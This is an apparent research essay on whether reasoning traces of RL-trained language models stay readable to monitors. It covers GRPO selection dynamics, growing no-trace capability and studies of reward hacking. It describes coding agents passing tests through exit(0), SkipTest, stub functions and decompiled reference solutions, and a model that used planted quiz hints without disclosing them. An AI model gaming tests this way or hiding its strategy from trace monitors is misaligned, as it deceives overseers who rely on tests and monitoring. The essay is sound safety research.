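Other traces might have helped where the model's own did not. On eight of the tasks with low scores, accuracy levelled off at around 30% under outcome reward alone, but reached 50% or more when the model had first imitated enough worked traces from a stronger model. The argument's second premise was that outcome reward favours whatever makes correct answers more reliable, but it can favour helpful traces only if the model already produces them now and then. Consistent with this, tasks that began training with high causal importance or sufficiency tended to end with it.

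Yu and colleagues tested a small model on puzzles where it already had some success. This excluded tasks on which it always failed, which may well include those that most need long written reasoning. The results are therefore better evidence about tasks near the point where written steps become necessary than about tasks far beyond it.

Even high scores would not have settled whether the traces were open. A loan trace that omits nationality but describes precarious finances and predicts trouble with repayments would probably score well on both measures, because the model follows it and a reader can infer the rejection from it.

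### The boundary of necessity moves

Which tasks need a trace depends on the model, and newer models need one for fewer tasks. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) tracked no-trace capability, meaning how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning. They found that it improves as the base model's perplexity falls, and that some architecture changes also improve it.

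A base model is one that has been through pretraining, where it learns to predict large amounts of text, but not yet reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. One likely reason for the connection is that human text leaves out much of the working. A textbook may give the result of a calculation without the steps, and a model can predict that result well only if it can work it out internally.

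Developers try to lower perplexity because doing so makes models better at nearly everything. As a by-product, models get better at answering without written steps, before any reinforcement learning on final answers and without any incentive to conceal their reasoning. Wang and colleagues expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written steps, though they call their measures imperfect proxies for monitorability.

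*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026) collected further evidence of a strong correlation between the two and urged all the leading companies to publish their figures, as OpenAI had. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and larger, so a correlation across models cannot show that perplexity itself is the cause. This offers little reassurance to anyone relying on models needing written steps, because the other possible causes are improving too.

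Architecture can move the boundary more directly. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, recounts a press report that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra, the model in the filler experiment, with recurrent depth. A network with recurrent depth runs some of its layers more than once before it produces a token, so it can do more steps in a row without writing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim takes this to mean that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

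How reassuring that factor is depends on the task. When each step has to wait for the one before, doubling the depth doubles the length of the chain a network can handle. On the bookshelf task, a network can combine instructions in pairs, so doubling the depth allows twice as many rounds and squares the length of the list it can handle. If ten rounds are enough for about a thousand instructions, twenty are enough for about a million. A better-trained network can also do more with the same number of layers.

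*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates Astra's 50% time horizon without written reasoning, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The researchers tested Astra on 37 sets of problems for which they had estimates of how long people take. They put the horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same group had estimated 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

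The figure is uncertain. Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the sets, which left too few failures to fit a curve to, and the unadjusted estimate was 2.5 hours. The testers lowered it to about 19 minutes by adding ten imaginary sets of very long problems and assuming that Astra would fail all of them. One commenter objected that nothing in the data supported this. The testers replied that Astra does badly even on some short puzzles, so it would surely fail some very long ones, and that other reasonable choices give medians between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours. Using only the sets that each allow a usable estimate gives a median horizon of 2 to 3 minutes, no better than the earlier figure for GPT-5.5, but this leaves out the problems that Astra does best on.

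The raw scores don't depend on any of these choices, and most of them rose.

| Problems, answered without a trace | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract patterns) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1% | 55% |
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

Some of these gains could come from memory, because the benchmarks are public and a model that has seen a problem in training can recall the answer without working it out. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is also inexact, because the testers gave Astra a new prompt written to stop it from reasoning before it answered. Still, Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten look-ups, and the argument from depth is about tasks like this, where each step needs the result of the one before. Astra's low scores on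 Sudoku and KenKen suggest that it would still need to write out steps for many other tasks.

Other evidence points in the same direction. According to the same post, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, had estimated Astra's no-trace horizon at 30 minutes on mathematics alone. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable appear to be weakening in this testing. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

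OpenAI still relies on a version of the necessity argument. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's traces are less likely to include incriminating information than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had seen no sign of reasoning encoded in ordinary text, and concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This inference is sensible, but how much protection it offers depends on which tasks Astra can do with little reasoning, and these may include problems that take a person half an hour.

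In the comments on the post about Astra's time horizon, one commenter pointed out that even four minutes is long enough for a person to consider whether to escape and which harmless-looking actions would help them explore how. Another thought that 15 minutes to an hour would not be enough for real long-term planning or for getting past good monitors, if the companies were competent. The first commenter had added that a model on a long task can think silently any number of times. This repeated silent thinking is a serious problem for the argument from usefulness, because a model may need a trace to complete a task without needing it for every decision within the task. An agent may need a hundred pages of working to rewrite a large program, and still be able to decide in a single silent step to skip one of the tests.

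## Second argument: reasoning that leads to reward is reinforced

An agent that can silently decide to skip a test might still write the decision down. Under the argument from selection, we should expect it to do so if responses that state the plan have tended to score better than responses that leave it out. This is a weaker condition than the one in the argument from usefulness, because the writing only has to accompany success, not cause it.

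How strongly training selects for such writing follows, at least in an idealised case, from the rule that adjusts the model after each round.

### One number for every token

Most of the methods in use are policy-gradient algorithms, which, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, update the model from responses that it has recently generated. ("Policy" is the field's word for the model under training.) Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write the goal of this training as the expected sum of the rewards for all the tokens in a response. An outcome reward makes every term zero except the one for the last token, so the goal reduces to the expected score of the response as a whole:

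J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]

Here θ is the model's parameters, x the prompt, y the response and R its score. The direction in which to move the parameters so that J rises fastest is

∇J = E[R(x, y) × Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

where π(yₜ | …) is the probability the model gives to its t-th token after everything that precedes it. Each term of the sum is a direction that would make one token more likely. The sum runs over the whole response, and a single number, the score, multiplies all of it.

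In practice the algorithm replaces the raw score with the advantage, which measures how much better a response did than the others drawn for the same prompt. The method behind both R1-Zero and the loan model, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), draws G responses with scores r₁ to r_G and computes

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the scores) / (standard deviation of the scores)

θ_new = θ + η × (1/G) × Σᵢ Aᵢ × Σₜ ∇ log π(yᵢ,ₜ | x, yᵢ,₁ … yᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

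where η is the learning rate. (Working versions also limit the size of each change, and often penalise drift from the starting model.) For the five attempts at 17 × 24, the mean score is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.49.

| Response | Score | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| Clean working, 408 | 1 | +0.82 |
| Slip caught by a check, 408 | 1 | +0.82 |
| Same slip, not caught, 404 | 0 | −1.22 |
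| Hardly any trace, 400 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Two slips that cancel, 408 | 1 | +0.82 |

The third response correctly calculated that 17 × 20 is 340, yet the update makes that step less likely and reinforces the false 330 in the last response. Over thousands of responses, such accidents largely cancel, since correct steps lead to correct answers more often than false ones do. But a phrase that regularly appears in successful responses still becomes more common, whatever the reason for the association. Pan and colleagues attribute this difficulty, known as credit assignment, to the reward arriving only at the end.

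The same update also changes how the model gets from the text to the answer. When the loan model approves a Canadian and scores well, training makes the trace more likely after that prompt, and "approve" more likely after the prompt and trace together. Because the prompt contains the word "Canadian", each success can strengthen a direct connection from "Canadian" to "approve", even when the trace states the rule in full.

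Separating these effects requires intervening on the trained model. Selvendran (2026), in *CO-GRAFT*, did this for small agents that answer questions by searching for documents. He divided the agent's work into reasoning, deciding whether to search again, writing the search query and extracting the final answer. He tested all 16 combinations of having the trained or untrained model write each part, then divided the total gain in accuracy among the parts. Writing better queries never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. In larger models, and in models that already gave well-formatted answers, extracting the answer accounted for more of the gain and reasoning for less. This is only indirect evidence about traces, because extraction differs from silent reasoning, but it does show that when a reward is spread evenly over a response, the improvement can come from quite a small part of it.

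### How fast a stated strategy would spread

Suppose that a share p of the model's responses to some prompt state the rule that earns the reward. Those responses score R₁ on average and the rest score R₀, so the overall mean is R̄ = pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀. As an idealisation, let each round of training multiply the probability of every response by 1 + s(R − R̄), where s is a step size. Responses above the mean become more common and those below it less common, in proportion to the distance. The new share is then

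p_new = p × [1 + s(R₁ − R̄)]

Since R₁ − R̄ = (1 − p)(R₁ − R₀), the change is

Δp = s × p(1 − p) × (R₁ − R₀)

This is an illustration, and its step size, s, is not the learning rate of any real network. With s = 0.1 and a reward gap of 0.5, a model that states the rule in 40% of its responses will state it in 41.2% after one round, a gain of 0.1 × 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.012. A model that states it once in a thousand responses gains about 0.00005.

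The second figure is small, but the growth compounds. While p is small, it rises by about 5% a round, so starting with p ten times smaller adds only about 47 rounds. Going from one in a thousand to 40% would take about 130 rounds, well within the length of an ordinary training run. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses a simple model of this general type to study how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects what it learns, and calls one of the patterns "rich-get-richer".

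Rare behaviour grows even more slowly under other idealisations. If a single parameter z sets the share, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then ordinary gradient ascent on the average reward moves z by s × p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀). The share moves by p(1 − p) times that amount, so the factor p(1 − p) now appears twice. At 40% the gain per round falls to about 0.003, and at one in a thousand it falls to 0.00000005, so the model would stay near its starting point for a very long time. Real networks fit neither version exactly, because changing one parameter alters many behaviours at once. But in both versions the change has the same sign, and it is zero when either p or the reward gap is zero.

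### Strategies that no trace states

If p is exactly zero, even a large reward gap makes no difference. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly argues that exploration determines which of a model's motives the reward function "ever gets to evaluate".

A very small p can have the same effect, because the formula gives the average change over infinitely many samples, and a finite run can easily include none of the rare responses. R1-Zero's run produced about 5.3 million responses (10,400 steps of 512 each). A kind of trace with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each response would have turned up about five times, and a much shorter run on a small model would probably have missed it.

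The loan model's failure to mention nationality seems to be such a case, as *Do models say what they learn?* concedes in retrospect. The problem was worse because the task has only two possible answers. A model that knows nothing about the rule still guesses right about half the time, so in a typical early group four of the eight responses are correct and each gets an advantage of +1. If one of those four had included the reasoning "Canadian, therefore approve", it would have got the same +1 as the three lucky guesses.

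On a hard problem, where guessing fails, a rare success gets a much larger advantage. If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. Training therefore reinforces a new strategy unusually strongly when it first appears in writing and solves a problem the model otherwise can't.

The variety of the training also matters. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of when training selects for reward-seeking reasoning, in which a model thinks explicitly about what will score well, over habits that score well without such thought. In the toy model, more diverse training can offset a lower starting probability. Presumably this is because a general way of reasoning earns reward in many environments, while each narrow habit earns it in only one. If stating one's strategy is a similarly general habit, training on a thousand kinds of task may spread it where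 training on loan applications alone would not. This hypothesis extends a result from a toy model to a different trait, and the loan study can't test it because it used only one task.

### When silence pays as well

The reward gap shrinks as the model learns to get from the prompt to the answer without stating the rule, which raises R₀. This is like the imaginary coding agent that came to hack almost as often without announcing it. Once responses that don't state the rule score as well as those that do, the gap is zero, and selection stops raising the rate at which the model states the rule, whatever that rate is by then.

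*Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes this as a race between explicit and implicit reasoning. When training converges, the mixture of traces at that moment "will be ossified forever".

The simple formula shows how much can depend on timing. Suppose the step size is still 0.1, and the gap starts at 0.5 and halves every fixed number of rounds as the silent route improves. The table gives the share of responses that state the rule once the gap has closed.

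| Rounds for the gap to halve | Starting from 0.1% | Starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 58% |
| 50 | 3% | 96% |
| 100 | 56% | over 99% |

All six imaginary models learn to follow the rule perfectly, but they differ greatly in how often they write that they are following it. Their final scores would not show this difference. A rule that is easy to absorb, such as one linking a single word to one of two answers, belongs in the top row.

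The way GRPO computes advantages limits further change even more. When all eight responses to an applicant get the same score, all eight advantages are zero. If the trained loan model had kept its 99.5% accuracy with random sampling turned on, all eight scores would have matched in about 96% of its groups, and the reward from those groups would not have changed the model's wording or anything else.

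This also explains why text can remain in a trace after it stops being useful. If a sentence doesn't affect the reward, training creates no pressure either to write it or to remove it. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues against its author's earlier assumption that reinforcement learning would make traces efficient, with every token serving a purpose. Training samples responses and reinforces those that score well, which is closer to evolution than to design, and evolution leaves vestigial organs behind. The post points out that a model that learned to write only what it needed would eventually write nothing in the loan task, which apparently nobody expects.

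Useless text of this kind can still be accurate. The post describes a coding agent, trained by OpenAI on outcomes alone, that writes in a short trace that it will get rid of the tests and then does so. The author guesses that the agent first learned to delete the tests after an honest attempt had failed, and later sometimes deleted them straight away, which scored better because it avoided the risk of submitting a wrong solution. By then it could probably have made the edit without announcing it. If so, the trace states the strategy but plays no part in producing it, as in the earlier case of the model that explains why people in Paris speak French. A monitor that reads the trace would still catch the cheating, but the agent would be announcing it only out of habit, and a fairly weak pressure could remove the announcement.

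A penalty on length would be one such pressure. A commenter on the post doubted that vestigial text would survive a long run that aggressively penalised long traces, at least on familiar inputs, and suggested that R1 rambles because DeepSeek did not train it with such a penalty. The author agreed that a penalty would probably fix the problem, but noted that it is technically a form of supervision of the trace. In the loan task it would probably lead to no trace at all. The author prefers to keep the leftover text, as biologists keep fossils, for what it suggests about how the model used to think. (The post also warns that a penalty could reward packing hidden reasoning into fewer words.)

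The commenter's point is stronger than it sounds because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which magnifies a small penalty when nothing else distinguishes the responses. Suppose that all eight responses are correct, but four of them state the reason and lose 0.01 points for the extra length. The scores are then 0.99 and 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The four that state the reason get an advantage of −1 and the other four get +1, exactly as if the first four had given the wrong answer.

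### Text that travels with success

The product p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀) is also the covariance between stating the rule and the score, a standard measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. The formula holds whether or not stating the rule causes the higher score. The same formula gives the change in frequency of any other feature of a response, such as containing the word "wait" or calling a deficit slight.

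*Do models say what they learn?* contains what is in effect a test of this. For each hidden rule, the experimenters took the model as it was before training and computed the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no variables, between using the attribute as a reason and giving the correct answer. They then plotted it against the change in how often the model used the attribute as a reason by the end of training. Where the early correlation was positive, the rate tended to rise, and where it was negative, the rate tended to fall. In the notation above, with r for the overall share of correct answers, the coefficient is

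φ = (R₁ − R₀) × √[p(1 − p)] / √[r(1 − r)]

so it always has the same sign as the reward gap, and the direction of the trend is what the simple formula predicts.

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* works through the two rules about net income, which show how the same process can select for openness or against it. An untrained model that mentions an applicant's income will nearly always treat a surplus as a reason to approve. If the hidden rule is to approve applicants with a surplus, those traces lead to correct answers and training reinforces them. If the hidden rule is the reverse, the same traces lead to wrong answers. The model is very unlikely to think of approving only people who overspend. It is much more likely to leave income out, or dismiss the surplus as small, and then be swayed by something else, such as a master's degree. Those traces lead to correct answers more often than the sensible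 ones, so training reinforces them instead. The distorted accounts of small surpluses and slight deficits under this rule could therefore be text that happened to precede correct answers, rather than an attempt to disguise anything.

However, the correlation analysis compares only a handful of rules and relies on the same doubtful judge. The changes were also modest. An early correlation can predict the direction of the change without predicting its size, because the gap that produced it closes within about 150 steps.

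A subtler problem is that the test computes one correlation per rule over many applicants, whereas GRPO compares only responses to the same applicant. Pooling applicants can produce a correlation that doesn't exist for any one of them. For example, under the surplus rule, one applicant might have a healthy surplus and another might roughly break even. For the first, the model cites income in 60% of its responses and answers correctly in 80%, whether or not it cites income. For the second, it cites income in 10% and answers correctly in 20%, again whether or not it cites income. When the responses are pooled, those that cite income are right 71% of the time and the others 38%, a gap of 0.33. But the gap for each applicant is zero, so GRPO would not select for citing income. A better test would compute the correlation separately for each applicant and then average the results.

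Passages of self-correction may be another example of text that accompanies success. R1-Zero's growing use of "wait" was the first piece of evidence for open traces, on the assumption that the model had learned a useful habit and was displaying it. *Backtracking is Decorative* tested this assumption in models trained with reinforcement learning. Before the model writes "Wait", the researchers found, an internal signal is present that drives the decision to break off and try something else. Removing the signal cut backtracking roughly in half, but the models got the right answer just as often, in several model families and on both mathematical and other problems.

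About half of the backtracking remained, and that half may have been the useful part. An experiment on finished models also can't show that the habit was useless while they were learning; it may be vestigial in the sense described above. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* recommends that anyone reading a trained model's trace ask why text like it accompanied high reward during training, rather than how the text helps the model reach its answer.

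### Measuring the pressures

The dispute about what training selects for has mostly consisted of verbal arguments like these, with toy formulas attached. On 3 December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, co-written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework meant to put such arguments on a common scale. It describes quantitatively the training pressures that make some traits of a model more common during reinforcement learning. The researchers verified the framework empirically across different training pipelines and models. They are mainly interested in misaligned traits. A developer who knows which pressure makes such a trait more common can change that pressure instead of suppressing the trait itself.

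The word "pressures" is plural, which is the most important difference from the simple formula. The formula has only one pressure, the reward gap for the trait itself, while a real run has others. In the loan experiment, for example, the published settings include a penalty, with a weight of 0.04, for drifting from the original chat model. The penalty applies to the trace as well as the answer, so it slightly favours what the original model would have written, which was about income and job security. A penalty this weak did not stop the model from learning the rule. But once the silent route works and the reward gap is zero, it may be the only pressure left on the wording. This would fit the nearly unchanged share of traces that mention nationality, but testing it would require a run without the penalty.

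A trait can also spread because training rewards it on other tasks. A model that learns to state its plans on hard mathematics, where this raises its reward, may keep stating them on easy tasks, where it doesn't. The simple formula, applied to the easy tasks alone, would predict no change. A useful measurement for the argument from selection would take "states the strategy" as the trait and separate how much of its rise or fall comes from the reward gap on the task in question, from other tasks, and from penalties like the one above. Apollo Research argues that quantitative measurements give people common ground for testing qualitative arguments against each other, and the three arguments for open traces are good candidates for such testing.

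### Where selection does favour an open trace

None of this refutes the argument from selection. Training does make traces that state the successful strategy more common when those traces are correct more often than the rest and the model already writes them occasionally. A defender can add that the loan task is close to the worst possible case for the argument, because it has only two possible answers and a one-word rule.

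The loan study contains a favourable case. The rule that approved applicants with a surplus was the only one that the trained model regularly gave as a reason. *Do models say what they learn?* also cites the coding agents that Baker and colleagues studied, which typically wrote out the complicated cheats they had discovered. A complicated cheat is hard to carry out silently at first, so the gap is wide and stays wide for longer.

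Developers can also change the starting rate. Yu and colleagues got their small model past a plateau on some puzzles by training it to imitate a stronger model's traces. In the formula, imitation raised p from nearly zero to a level at which selection could act. Something similar should work for openness. A model trained on enough examples that name the deciding factor will sometimes name it unprompted, and further training can then reinforce this on tasks where it helps. The table of imaginary models suggests that this head start matters most when the silent route is quick to learn.

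The size of the gap is harder to control, because it depends on how well the model does without stating its strategy. If the gap stayed at 0.5, a trait found in 5% of responses would spread to half of them in about 60 rounds. If it stayed at 0.1, this would take about 300 rounds, and the model would have all that time to get better at answering without stating its strategy. GPT-6 Astra already scores about 77% on competition mathematics with no trace, so a trace that states the method can raise its average score by at most 0.23, even before reinforcement learning improves its performance without one.

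## Learned shortcuts: which ones models write down

In early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported what models write when they have learned a reward hack, which is a way of scoring well without doing the intended task. OpenAI's models usually described their hacks in the trace, while Anthropic's almost never did. Neither company's reward depended on the trace's contents, so the difference must have come from the tasks, the models or how the researchers measured disclosure.

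### Coding agents that announced their hacks

Baker and colleagues watched a frontier model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini while it trained on coding tasks. In each task, the model received a small body of code and had to add a feature so that a set of automated tests would pass. The model alternated between writing reasoning and opening or editing files until it finished.

During the run, the model found two hacks that worked on nearly every task. One exploited a bug that let it end the program with exit(0) before all the tests had run. The other raised a SkipTest exception, which made the testing software skip its checks. The model also found hacks for particular problems. Where the tests checked little, it wrote empty stand-ins for the functions it was supposed to build. It also read the expected values out of the test files, decompiled leftover files that contained the reference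 solution, and wrote its own version of a whole library to override the library's checking functions.

The traces were sometimes explicit about this. In one, the model noted that the tests checked only a certain function and that a genuine solution would be "Hard". It then considered how to "fudge" the problem, and made the checking function always return true.

To measure how much the traces helped reveal hacking, the researchers had GPT-4o look for it once with only the model's actions and final output, and once with the traces as well. The two widespread hacks leave recognisable strings in the code, so the researchers could find them afterwards with a simple text search and count how many GPT-4o had caught with and without the traces.

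| What the monitor saw | exit(0) hacks caught | SkipTest hacks caught | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and output | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, output and trace | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The monitor behind the 95% figure could see the code as well as the trace, so that figure is not the share of traces that stated the hack. For at least 53% of the exit(0) hacks, the monitor caught the hack with the trace but missed it without, presumably because the trace revealed it. The extra detections did not come from flagging everything. About 77% of the alarms matched one of the two hacks, compared with 81% for the monitor without traces, and some of the other alarms may have flagged real hacks of another kind.

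There is no such independent count for the hacks that suited particular problems. Baker and colleagues report anecdotally that they found few hacks the monitor had missed. However, both the monitor and the researchers would be most likely to overlook unusual hacks that the model never mentioned.

A second, less capable agent gives a cleaner figure. The researchers trained it on similar tasks and left the test files open to editing, though the prompt told the agent not to touch them. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the tests as edited but failed some of them once the edits were undone. This time the monitor read only the trace, and by late in training it caught nearly all of the cheating. The monitor had not changed. The agent had become more forthright. (Runs that penalised such traces turned out very differently, and they bear on the argument from motive.)

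This agent wrote in its trace that it was doing something the prompt had forbidden. This is evidence against the explanation that the loan model left nationality out of its trace because it is an unacceptable reason for a loan decision.

### Quiz hints that went unmentioned

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) planted the shortcut themselves. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a fragment of grading code, that pointed to a wrong answer, and rewarded the model for choosing that answer. They did this in several artificial environments, and the model learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of prompts. In more than half of the environments, it mentioned the hint in less than 2% of its traces.

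In one example, a question asks which of four things increases cancer risk, and the hint points to fish. The model writes a long explanation of why fish is correct and never mentions the hint. In other traces, it reasons towards the correct answer, then abruptly switches to the hinted one. The loan model did much the same with applicants' finances, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far larger and more capable.

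The two companies measured slightly different things. Chen and colleagues counted admissions, a measure of verbalisation, whereas Baker and colleagues counted successful detections, a measure of monitorability. A monitor that could see the hint in the prompt might well flag a trace in which the model argues for obesity and then answers "fish", so the monitorability of the quiz traces was probably higher than 2%. But the difference in measurement cannot explain much of the contrast, because the monitor for the smaller coding agent also had to rely on the trace, and it caught nearly everything.

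### An early rise and a plateau

Chen and colleagues had expected outcome reward to make a model mention hints more often. They reasoned that harder tasks would make the model rely more on its trace, and that it would then be more likely to mention a hint that had influenced it. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding correct answers. At intervals they tested it on multiple-choice questions with hints and counted how often it mentioned a hint it had used.

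| Test | Relative rise early in training | Level at which it stopped rising |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 63% | 28% |
| GPQA (harder science questions) | 41% | 20% |

These figures imply starting rates of roughly 17% and 14%. The rates then stopped rising despite much more training, so a reader of the final model's traces would still have missed the hint's influence in about three-quarters of cases.

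The early rise supports the three arguments in a way that the loan experiment could not. The training problems were ordinary mathematics and coding, so the model had no direct reason to learn to mention hints. It apparently learned a more general habit of writing down what it was considering, which carried over to the quizzes. The plateau is harder to interpret. Perhaps rewards for mathematics and coding could spread the habit no further, and more training improved only the model's skill at those problems. Chen and colleagues suggest that the quiz questions may instead have been too easy to require a trace.

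Another of their findings complicates the second explanation. Models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, as the lower figures for GPQA also suggest. If difficulty alone made traces more open, models should have mentioned hints more often on those questions. However, a hard question does not make the hint hard to use. Copying an answer from a fragment of grading code takes no more reasoning for a quantum chemistry question than for a geography question, and the harder question gives the model more incentive to copy.

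### Reasoning models compared with ordinary ones

If outcome reward makes traces more open, models trained with a lot of it should disclose more than ordinary chat models. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that they do, by a wide margin. The researchers put seven kinds of cue into exam questions, kept the cases in which the cue changed the model's answer, and had another model judge whether the trace indicated that the cue had made a difference. Repeating the text of the cue did not count.

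| Cue | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor favours an answer | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square marks the answer, as in the examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| "Are you sure?" from the user | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

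The most useful comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base model. R1 acknowledged the professor's influence 59% of the time and V3 only 7%, so the difference must come from what happened after pretraining. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of outcome reward, because R1, unlike R1-Zero, was also trained on written examples. V3's chat training may also have discouraged acknowledging the influence. When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score pairs of responses as a stand-in for the graders used in chat training, it gave higher scores to the ones that didn't acknowledge following the cue. Part of the gap may therefore be due to R1 having had less of this training.

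Chua and Evans also suggest how outcome reward could encourage disclosure without rewarding it directly. Models are often bad at combining facts that they have not written down. A model that writes "the professor says C" can then consider how much to trust the professor's opinion, and a general habit of listing relevant considerations would lead to more correct answers. The differences between cues fit this idea quite well. A professor's opinion and an argument are both evidence about the answer, while a user's "Are you sure?" is mostly social pressure, and writing it down does little to help solve the problem. This explanation is a guess, though, because the cues also differ in other ways.

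The table also shows that a single disclosure rate is a poor summary of a model, since Gemini's ranged from 68% to zero depending on the cue. In the tests that Chen and colleagues ran before any hack training, R1 mentioned hints more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on average, at 39% against 25%. But Claude mentioned a group of more worrying hints more often, at 41% against R1's 19%. That group included a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

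All these rates are probably a little too low, because models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason. Chua and Evans found that this happened in about 1% to 5% of cases, while the cues they studied changed answers in roughly 10% to 30%. If a cue appears to change 15 answers in 100, but three of those would have changed anyway, even a perfectly open model could truthfully acknowledge the cue in only 12 of the 15 cases, or 80%. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released a filtering method to make such tests more robust to this noise. The correction matters for comparing models that are already fairly open, but a rate of 2% would still be low after it.

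### Why coding agents talk and quiz-takers don't

At least four differences between the designs could explain the conflict. The loan experiment is a useful third case.

| | Coding agents | Quiz hints | Loan rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the shortcut requires | From one line of code to several edits | Choosing the hinted option | Linking one word to one of two answers |
| Where the model finds it | In the code and the testing system | In the prompt | Nowhere, except through the rewards |
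| Stated before training | Unknown | About 25% on average across hints | Apparently never |
| Model | One frontier, one smaller | Frontier | 7 billion parameters |
| Stated after training | Usually | Under 2% in most environments | Never |

The most popular explanation is the number of steps a hack needs, which follows from the argument from usefulness. A model can choose the hinted option in a single silent step, but it has to plan to decompile a file and extract a solution from it. Baker and colleagues' most elaborate hacks fit this explanation. Their two widespread hacks fit it less well, because exit(0) is about as short as a hack can be, and the model still revealed it in its trace more often than not. A defender could reply that even a short hack has to go in the right place, and that the trace lets an agent carry a plan from one action to the next. This is reasonable, but it changes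 the explanation, because the length of the whole task would then matter rather than the length of the hack.

Having to discover the hack afresh in each episode could also make a model more likely to write it down, though this does not seem to be necessary, at least over runs of this length. A coding agent often has to look through the files to find weak tests, and it would naturally write down a weakness it notices. In the quizzes, the hint was already in the prompt. But the smaller agent could edit the tests in every task, and its announcements became more reliable as cheating became routine. The frontier agent also had nothing left to discover once exit(0) worked nearly everywhere, but it is weaker evidence because the researchers fixed each widespread bug soon after noticing it, which left little time for the announcements to fade.

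The starting rate matters most for the argument from selection. A starting rate of zero may explain why the loan model doesn't mention its shortcut. It doesn't explain why the quiz model rarely mentions the hint, if that model started anywhere near the 25% average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Training should raise a rate like that if traces that mention the hint score better than the others. The quiz model's rate ended below 2% in most environments, so traces that mention the hint may have scored worse.

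This could happen because a model that mentions a suspicious hint may go on to reject it, and in these environments rejecting the hint loses the reward. Suppose that early in training the model follows the hint in 200 of 1,000 responses and mentions it in 50 of those 200, a disclosure rate of 25%. How selection changes that rate depends on the other 800 responses.

| Responses that mention the hint and reject it | Success rate when the hint is mentioned | Success rate when it isn't |
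|---|---|---|
| 400 of 800 | 50 of 450, or 11% | 150 of 550, or 27% |
| 80 of 800 | 50 of 130, or 38% | 150 of 870, or 17% |

Training would make mentions of the hint rarer in the upper row and more common in the lower row. The disclosure rate is 25% in both because the usual measure leaves out responses in which the model rejected the hint. These numbers are invented, but they show that the starting disclosure rate alone cannot predict the outcome. They also suggest why coding might be different. An agent that writes "let me skip the tests" has usually decided to skip them, so the statement occurs together with the rewarded action.

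Model size is the weakest of the four explanations. The quiz model was a frontier model and mostly did not write down its shortcut, while the smaller of the two coding agents wrote its shortcut down very often. The loan model was small and did not write its shortcut down. Size may still affect how often a given model writes down its shortcut on a given task, but across these models the rate does not consistently rise or fall with size.

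None of these experiments varied one of the four factors while holding the others constant. Chen and colleagues varied the type of hint, the difficulty of the questions and the amount of training on mathematics and coding. Baker and colleagues used two agents that differed in both capability and permissions. The explanations based on the number of steps, discovery and the starting rate are therefore still conjectures. To test them directly, researchers could give one model the same coding tasks with a hack that takes either one line or ten, and either describe the hack in the prompt or leave the model to find it. They would also need to record how often the model mentioned the hack and declined to use it.

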